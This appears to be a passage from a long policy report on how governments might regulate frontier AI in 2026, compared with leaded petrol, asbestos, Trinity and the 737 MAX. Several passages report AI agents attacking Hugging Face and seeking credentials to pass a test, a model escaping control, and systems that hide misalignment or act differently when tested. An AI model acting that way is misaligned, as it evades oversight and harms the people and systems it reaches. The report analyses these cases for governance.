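No federal law does either, but the White House has created a voluntary review. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences.

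The review may be less voluntary than it looks, since companies that want federal contracts may feel unable to refuse. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published the framework that governs it. This informal pressure could stop a dangerous release, but outsiders can't tell what standard officials apply or whether they apply it equally.

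The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on 29 September to adopt internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has since gained deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Missing these deadlines would not break the law.

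Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Power to block a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | None |
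| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Risk assessment for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, mainly for models on the EU market |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Up to 30 days' government access before release | None formally |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors | None |
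| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests before internal or external deployment | Yes |

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would do the most about internal deployment. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt systems almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if it became law on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028, several months after Jurkovic expects superintelligence if nobody slows down.

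### Deciding without a reliable test

No accepted test can show that a system is aligned, so a regulator with the power to block systems would have to decide on weak evidence. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which five are dangerous, and the regulator's tests flag 80% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the safe ones. The regulator would block four dangerous systems and 19 safe ones, and approve one dangerous system. If a catastrophe is bad enough, blocking every flagged system is much better than approving everything. But every blocked developer could correctly say that its system was probably safe, and the regulator could rarely prove that blocking a system had prevented harm.

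Much therefore depends on who has to prove what. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

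Requiring governments to show an imminent danger before they act could work for a model that helps people build weapons, because testers can demonstrate the danger. It would work poorly for hidden misalignment. METR's reviewers, for example, doubted that Anthropic had ruled out misalignment but still guessed that the risk was low, so a government held to this standard probably could not have acted on their review. If developers instead had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system was aligned, none could do so today, and the rule would amount to a ban.

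In his November essay, Amodei supports a broader power than Anthropic's draft would grant. He would let the government block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, if they posed an unacceptable risk. He wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers the government's judgement to that of companies weighing the risks and benefits of their own products.

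A regulator also needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for testing before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing body. If CAISI had too few people to test each new model properly, it would have to delay releases or approve systems it had barely tested.

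### Limits that don't require a verdict on alignment

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by limiting something it can measure. Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much to rely on such limits.

Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This rewards developers who make real progress on safety, since they can continue while others wait. But it depends on judging whether a developer's safety measures are good enough.

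The AI Futures Project sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. To enforce a cap, inspectors would need records of how companies use their chips and a reliable way to tell research from serving customers, but they would not have to decide whether any model was aligned. However, a cap would slow careful and careless companies alike, and better methods would gradually weaken it. If new methods tripled the value of computing power every year, halving that power would set researchers back by less than eight months. The delay would be longer if the cap also slowed the discovery of new methods, as it is partly meant to do.

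Waiting periods between finishing a model and using it for AI research are even simpler to verify. Inspectors would need to know when training ended and what staff then used the model for. But a rule that covers only "significantly" more capable models gives developers a reason to improve them in many small steps, and someone has to decide which steps count as significant.

The draft SAFE AI Act would allow several of these approaches. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or to limit the inputs to their development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs seem more practical for now, because a limit on capabilities needs tests that developers can't outgrow or game. But limits on inputs only postpone the judgement about alignment, because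 someone eventually has to decide when it is safe to lift them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company, where they would check whether safety practices were adequate and worked as described. Such evaluators could learn of an internal model long before its release, and might have questioned OpenAI's decisions in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

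Supporters of the idea disagree about who should choose and pay the evaluators. Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

A fixed fee doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator may still want next year's contract. Companies could also try several evaluators until one approves their system. If each of five evaluators had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, a company that could try all five would get approval 41% of the time, compared with 10% if the government assigned one evaluator at random. Requiring every assessment to go to the government, whatever the result, would remove much of this advantage.

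In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups asked the Senate to require independent audits before both internal and external deployment. They complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, also called for "truly independent monitors" (Schiff, 2026).

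Others think a market can keep evaluators honest. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom supported the original FRONTIER Act because it would create competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Such accountability works best for common failures, which soon show which verifiers are careless. A verifier that missed a rare, catastrophic fault could have an excellent record until the fault caused a disaster.

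The SAFE AI Act draft would use government staff instead. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that this could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. But government evaluators answer to politicians, who may want a launch to go ahead, and come from the same small pool of experts as everyone else. Two people who wrote *Trust but Verify* now work at Anthropic and at the California office that administers SB 53, respectively, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they can make officials reluctant to offend a future employer.

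### Reasons to act and reasons to wait

American officials most openly cite rivalry with China as their reason for holding back. Trump said he had not signed the executive order in May because he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). A president who thinks China will build the same system anyway has a reason to approve one he would otherwise block, just as a company has a reason to build a system it thinks a competitor will build anyway.

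Lobbying pushed in the same direction. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that Trump reportedly dropped the first version of the order after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Companies also lobby to shape rules, not always to block them. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state AI laws, although Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted by Lotz).

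Stopping a large developer would also hurt many other businesses. For example, the suppliers, lenders and shareholders who rely on Anthropic's spending commitments would object to any order that threatened those commitments. As the economy depends more on AI companies, a government loses more by stopping them.

However, a poll commissioned by the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races, but campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety did well.

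Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, aimed for uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. But the revised FRONTIER Act has lost its Republican co-leader, and only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act draft. Trump could veto any of them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Public concern has made a law much more likely, but none has passed yet.

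Talks with China could weaken the strongest argument for waiting. The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement included this. Either government could use a hotline to warn the other after something goes wrong, but neither could use it to check what the other is building. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while the two countries cooperate on safety. The restrictions may help preserve the American lead, but they give China less reason to trust an agreement.

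### When the government wants the system

Governments are also customers for AI. Trump's executive order directs federal agencies to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and gives the government early access to powerful models. Officials reviewing a model that is very good at finding security flaws may therefore work for a government that badly wants to use it.

The pressure to deploy is strongest in defence. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department declared it a supply chain risk. The dispute was about permitted uses rather than alignment, but a government willing to punish a company for those limits might also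 punish one that withheld a system because it could not verify the system's aims.

The usual checks are also weaker for military and national security AI. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Secrecy keeps out independent evaluators, journalists and most legislators, so fewer people could notice a fault or object to a deployment. If a government decided it needed an unverified system to keep up with a rival, the official responsible for blocking the system might work for the administration that ordered it.

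## What happened with earlier technologies known to be hazardous?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the closest evidence of what people would do comes from older technologies. In each of the four cases below, someone had pointed out a serious danger before the technology went into use or while its use was still growing.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. The fuel went on sale in 1923, and in 1924 workers who made the additive at a Standard Oil refinery became violently ill. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, six of them died, as did 11 workers at similar plants elsewhere. A company spokesman told reporters that "Nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest."

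The danger to workers was public knowledge within months. Some cities and states banned leaded gasoline in the mid-1920s, as *Ethyl lead gas history* recounts, and Yandell Henderson, a gas warfare expert at Yale, warned that it would poison the public. The companies suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May, according to the Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead (1959). But nobody yet knew how much harm small amounts of lead in exhaust would do over decades.

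Rosner and Markowitz, two historians of public health, describe a dispute over whether the industry had to prove leaded gasoline safe or health experts had to prove it dangerous. In practice, the burden fell on the experts. A government committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. For about 40 years, an industry-funded laboratory produced most of that research. Its director, Robert Kehoe, also advised the company that sold the lead additive, and he maintained that the body could cope with low levels of lead. Kitman (2000), in *The Secret History of Lead*, blames the profit motive of General Motors, Du Pont and Standard Oil. Ethanol also reduced engine knocking, but the companies could not control it with a patent.

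Independent research in the 1960s showed that modern people carried far more lead than their ancestors. From 1975, leaded petrol became much easier to give up because most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins these converters. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to do so in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that lead from petrol had lowered Americans' IQ by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person.

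### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Only scientists and officials on the secret American bomb project, and some of their German counterparts, knew of this possibility. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

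Teller asked a colleague, Emil Konopinski, to work out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons radiate it away, so the physicists compared that loss with the energy that fusion would supply. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look greater, such as that nitrogen nuclei fuse nearly every time they collide with enough energy. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Heating a large enough ball of air to the most worrying temperature would also have taken more than 1,000 tonnes of nuclear explosive, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms.

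The physicists tested the bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 because they were at war and trusted the calculation that it could not ignite the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets beforehand on whether it would destroy all life on Earth, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that physicists already knew the atmosphere would not ignite. In a 1991 interview quoted by the forum user undefined314, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that the calculation had "put the question really at rest".

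The surviving written report is slightly less final. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates it to April 1946, nine months after the test. Konopinski and his colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they strongly recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They were also considering much larger future bombs, so their recommendation does not show that they had doubts about Trinity.

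The calculation was right, and the feared catastrophe did not happen. But radioactive dust fell on nearby ranches and towns, and the Army had not warned the residents. Congress did not extend its compensation scheme to them until 2025. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. The Trinity physicists' pessimistic assumptions gave them some protection against an error like this, but nobody outside the project could check their work or refuse the risk.

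### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, the company added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The report also says that in 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger the software.

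Boeing recorded the simulator result in at least six internal documents. It found no evidence that it had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and no rule required it to. The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to act on its behalf. Four of them knew about the result, and investigators found no sign that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure. Most pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to let it remove mention of the software from their manual.

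The pressure came from Boeing's rival Airbus, which had launched a more fuel-efficient plane in December 2010. In 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, said it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new model, estimated to cost $10 billion. It updated the 737 instead, for about $3 billion, and promised airlines that their pilots would not need expensive simulator training. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, cut 2,000 hours from tests of the plane's electronics, and considered further cuts to flight-test support and simulator work.

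The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix, which it expected by July 2019.

The FAA's estimate covered a future fleet of 4,800 planes, but fewer than 400 were flying at the time. If the risk is proportional to the number of planes, the estimate implies about a 2.5% chance of another crash before July. However, the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly. If a quarter of pilots had failed to do so, the chance would have been close to 50%. The missing simulator result therefore mattered a great deal to the decision, although one test cannot show how often pilots would fail.

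A second plane crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the model three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Boeing changed the software to use two sensors and recommended the simulator training it had tried to avoid. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that the two crashes killed 346 people and cost the company billions of dollars. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. If they are right, the rules allowed a company to learn of a potentially fatal fault without disclosing it.

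### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral whose dust can cause lung scarring or cancer decades after people breathe it in. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories, dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898. In 1930 a British government study found scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, and in four out of five of those with at least 20 years in the job. Strong evidence linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960.

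Asbestos manufacturers knew much more about the dangers than their workers did. In 1935 the president of one American company wrote to another company's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Asbestos was also cheap and useful, and it saved lives by slowing fires. Because the diseases it causes take decades to appear, a new factory could seem safe for most of its owners' careers. World production kept growing until about 1977, almost 80 years after the first warning.

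Lawsuits and bans gradually reduced the use of asbestos. The largest American manufacturer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from people its products had harmed. Britain banned the last type still allowed there in 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned the rule two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome measure would be inadequate. In 2024, the agency banned the only type still being imported. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, mesothelioma from asbestos has killed hundreds of thousands of people.

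The European Environment Agency offers a general reason for such delays. The cost of preventing harm is usually immediate and it is clear who must pay, while the cost of doing nothing comes later and is spread less clearly. The agency also concluded that a lack of political will had mattered even more in its case histories than a lack of trusted information, a judgement repeated in its *Science for precautionary decision‑making*.

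### When people held back

Scientists and governments have also restrained technologies they feared. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 he and other leading researchers publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different organisms. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk. In 1976 the US government adopted rules for the research it funded, and it later loosened them as no evidence of harm appeared.

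Restraint took longer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that they would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries to halve their use of CFCs. Governments later agreed to phase them out completely. Du Pont, the largest producer, had supported international limits since 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. Members of the agreement restricted trade with countries outside it, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

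Dozens of countries forbid germline editing in human reproduction, meaning changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants could inherit. Restraint has been widespread, but in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Germline editing | Frontier AI |
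|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to hold back | Researchers, mostly with public funding | A small number of large producers | Scientists and fertility clinics | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
| Substitute | Safer versions of the experiments | Other chemicals | Screening embryos for inherited disease | Weaker or more specialised models |
| Money at stake | Little at the time | A small share of the main producers' sales | Little so far | The main business of several very large companies |
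| Sign of harm | None | A measurable hole in the ozone layer | Possible harm to identifiable children | Incidents that companies have been able to contain |

Visible harm helped strengthen the rules on CFCs, but the scientists at Asilomar acted without having seen any harm. In all three cases, people could get much of the technology's benefit in another way, and those who had to hold back gave up little money. These conditions probably made restraint much easier, although three hand-picked cases can't show how much each one mattered.

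### The alarms that people forget

The four hazardous technologies above are a biased sample, because people write histories of disasters and seldom of warnings that came to nothing. Looking only at ignored warnings that proved right makes it seem almost always foolish to ignore a warning. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its own case histories describe such warnings. For its first collection, the editors invited industry representatives to suggest precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples.

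Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms more systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second collection. They gathered 88 cases that critics had described as excessive regulation and compared each with later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and there was at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was not real.

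| What they concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Governments never regulated it | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The real risks on the critics' list included acid rain and ozone depletion. The four false alarms were a maize disease, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and swine flu.

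In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new flu that resembled the deadly strain of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but other officials thought distribution would then take too long. The programme vaccinated about 40 million people, and no epidemic came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and people who had received the vaccine were more likely to develop it. Hansen and Tickner still do not think the original decision was clearly wrong, given what officials knew and how many people a pandemic could have killed.

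The review concludes that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Its figures support the weaker conclusion that critics of regulation often call a risk imaginary when it is real or unsettled. The review did not count missed warnings in the same way, so it cannot show how much more common they are. The result also depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. If all 32 disputed cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. The definition leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation, such as the false claim that a measles vaccine caused autism, which led some British parents to refuse the vaccine.

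Nuclear power shows how hard it is to measure the downsides of caution. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, and some critics blame public fear for the country's later dependence on fossil fuels, which are also dangerous. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders fell sharply before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, mainly for economic reasons. Their review would miss any dangerous technology that was quietly abandoned early on.

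These histories therefore aren't a basis for estimating how likely people are to deploy a dangerous technology. But they show some of the ways it has happened, which is useful for comparing those technologies with AI.

### What carries over to AI

The Boeing case resembles AI development. A company facing a strong rival made the safety judgement and controlled the evidence, and the regulator's risk estimate depended on the information it had. METR also depends on what AI companies choose to show it. But aviation had two advantages over AI. Boeing could not sell the plane without a certificate, and governments could ground every aircraft within days of the second crash, whereas no government could recall every copy of an open-weight model.

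As with leaded petrol, the burden of proof falls on outsiders, who may struggle to show that a particular AI system is dangerous while companies keep working on it. But lead and asbestos caused damage slowly, so companies could deny it for decades, while a sudden AI catastrophe would be impossible to deny and could kill the people responsible. The people running AI companies therefore have a stronger personal reason for caution than lead producers had. The heads of several AI companies also warn publicly about the danger, while Kehoe and Midgley reassured the public about leaded petrol.

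Trinity involved a similar worst case, but its physicists could calculate the danger in a way AI developers cannot. They knew the main ways hot air gains and loses energy, so they could use pessimistic values for every uncertain number and still get a reassuring answer. Nobody has equations that predict a trained model's aims. AI developers come closest when they argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which resembles the argument that the bomb contained too little explosive. They have to make that argument again for every more powerful system. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, unlike lead, asbestos or air.

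The ozone agreement is a more hopeful comparison because it restrained competing companies in many countries. But compliance with it is much easier to check, because scientists can detect banned chemicals by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, which researchers later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. AI training can't be detected this way, so inspectors would have to rely on evidence such as chip sales, electricity use and access to data centres. These reveal much more about how much computing a company has than about what it is training.

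## Why do some people doubt that dangerous AI would be deployed?

Sceptics think people have stronger reasons to be careful with AI than they had with leaded petrol and asbestos, which companies sold despite warnings. If so, those cases are a poor guide to whether dangerous AI would be deployed.

### Developers would be among the victims

Some people doubt that dangerous AI would be deployed because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the AI company's head, staff and investors, and the officials who approved the launch. The owners of an asbestos factory, by contrast, could live far from the dust. Carlsmith counts this personal danger among several incentives for caution, along with regulation and financial losses.

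How much developers' desire to survive protects us depends on how likely they think a disaster is. If they believed deploying an AI had a 95% chance of killing everyone, no profit could make it worthwhile. At 1%, the personal danger is close to that of flying on the space shuttle, whose crew died on two of 135 missions, and NASA always had plenty of volunteers.

Developers may also underestimate the danger. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, but a chief executive who has watched it pass its tests puts the chance at 0.5%. An executive with 40 years left to live would then expect the launch to shorten their life by about ten weeks on average, when the true figure is eight years. Many ambitious people would give up ten weeks to build superintelligence, especially if they hoped it would cure diseases.

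Self-interest makes it very unlikely that developers would launch a system they were almost sure would kill them, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that they would. It does much less to stop developers who underestimate the danger, and it gives weaker protection against a disaster that costs trillions of dollars but leaves the developers alive.

### Customers want AI that works

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that businesses will keep people in control of AI mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Self-driving cars are their main example. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

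Cars are a favourable case for market pressure because crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do and market pressure has arguably not been enough.

Customers could find dangerous misalignment even harder to punish, because an AI system that would misbehave only when it had a real chance of gaining power might have a perfect record until then. Customers pay for everyday reliability, which both this system and a safe one would offer.

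Partial improvements in safety can increase the danger. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit. For example, a company might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe when society would accept only 0.01%. The company would not release a system with a 30% risk. If alignment work cut that risk to 0.5%, the company would release the system, and the public would face 50 times the risk it would accept. Further work could make the system safe enough for everyone, but the company would have little commercial reason to pay for it.

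The market will probably keep visibly unreliable AI out of important jobs. Carlsmith agrees, so his argument concerns systems that look good enough to deploy.

### Small accidents would come first

In 2020 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that if AI improves gradually, people should notice serious faults well before they could cause a catastrophe, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same frightening way. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that people could correct most problems even after a bad deployment, because they would have computer security, control over computing power and help from other AI systems, and no single system would be far ahead of the rest. He made exceptions for a sudden leap in capabilities and for many systems hiding the same fault for a long time.

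The incidents of 2026 tested part of this argument, and companies responded even though nobody was injured. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again after another model escaped in September. Company leaders called for a slower pace, Anthropic delayed its next model, and members of Congress drafted three sets of rules.

It is less clear that the response was enough. OpenAI's pauses were short, and its summer security improvements did not prevent the September escape. Congress has not passed a law. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks that AI can complete grew by a factor of about two and a half between the July attack and early December.

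The incidents are also weak evidence of how people would respond to a system that hid its faults, since the July agents made little effort to hide from people. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Warnings could then become rarer even if alignment had not improved, and developers might take a year with few warnings as a sign that it had. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is more pessimistic. He thinks only a narrow range of systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage but weak enough for people to stop.

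*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which compared people worried about AI with sceptics, found that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking were among the evidence most likely to change the sceptics' minds. The July attack was at best a partial demonstration, because the agents sought access to computers and credentials mainly to pass a test.

The response in 2026 is good evidence against the claim that developers would carry on unchanged after any warning. But they might still respond too briefly or too late, or never get a clear warning.

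### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more broadly that new AI abilities take a long time to change society, because companies first have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that by "normal" they mean that the controls people have used for other powerful technologies can also work for AI, not that AI is mundane or predictable.

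Some people doubt that dangerous AI would be deployed because they think a system has to prove reliable in unimportant tasks before anyone gives it important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would switch it off long before they put it in charge of anything serious. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect lies, and organisations can protect whatever the system might attack. Competitive pressure to cut corners on safety is also an old problem. Meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies all cut corners until regulation forced them to bear more of the cost.

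The essay acknowledges some exceptions. It leaves out military AI, and it allows that AI's competitive benefits might be unusually large or a very powerful company's mistake might harm everyone before the company failed.

This argument is weakest where it moves from trust in small tasks to trust in large ones. A robot that misunderstands its instructions fails early, but a system that understood what its owners wanted to see could pass every stage. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that AI's gradual effects do not make it a continuation of earlier technologies. Slow adoption protects least inside an AI company, because the company can use a new model immediately, without first turning it into a product.

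Narayanan (2026) clarifies in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In an online note a few months later, he pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain necessary for work that is hard to define as a task, which also helps them stay in control. But he thinks people could lose this control if AI ran the whole process of improving itself, and he suggests that regulators focus on that.

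Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) prefer to prepare society for failures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call alignment only one part of a broad set of defences, and resilience the most neglected part. Better-protected computer networks, for example, would limit the damage from a misaligned system as well as from criminals.

Kapoor and Narayanan are much less keen on stopping companies from releasing models. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that such restrictions would be costly and would not last, because rivals can match the most advanced models within months. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI justifies extraordinary rules because it develops dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. If rivals do catch up that quickly, restrictions are less useful, but more developers could also make a catastrophic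 mistake.

The normal-technology argument is a strong one against the idea that the whole economy will hand control to AI within a few years without anyone noticing problems. It is much weaker for military AI, which it excludes, and for AI research inside the leading companies. Narayanan and many of the people he criticises agree that fully automated AI research would be dangerous, but they disagree more about how soon it could happen.

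### Who benefits from talk of danger?

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Such talk can help their businesses by persuading investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful and encouraging governments to rely on the companies already building it. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay for safety reasons.

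A company's commercial motive is a reason to check its warnings, but it doesn't make them false. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues against dismissing belief in imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. Some evidence also comes from outside the companies. Hugging Face detected the July attack and announced it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

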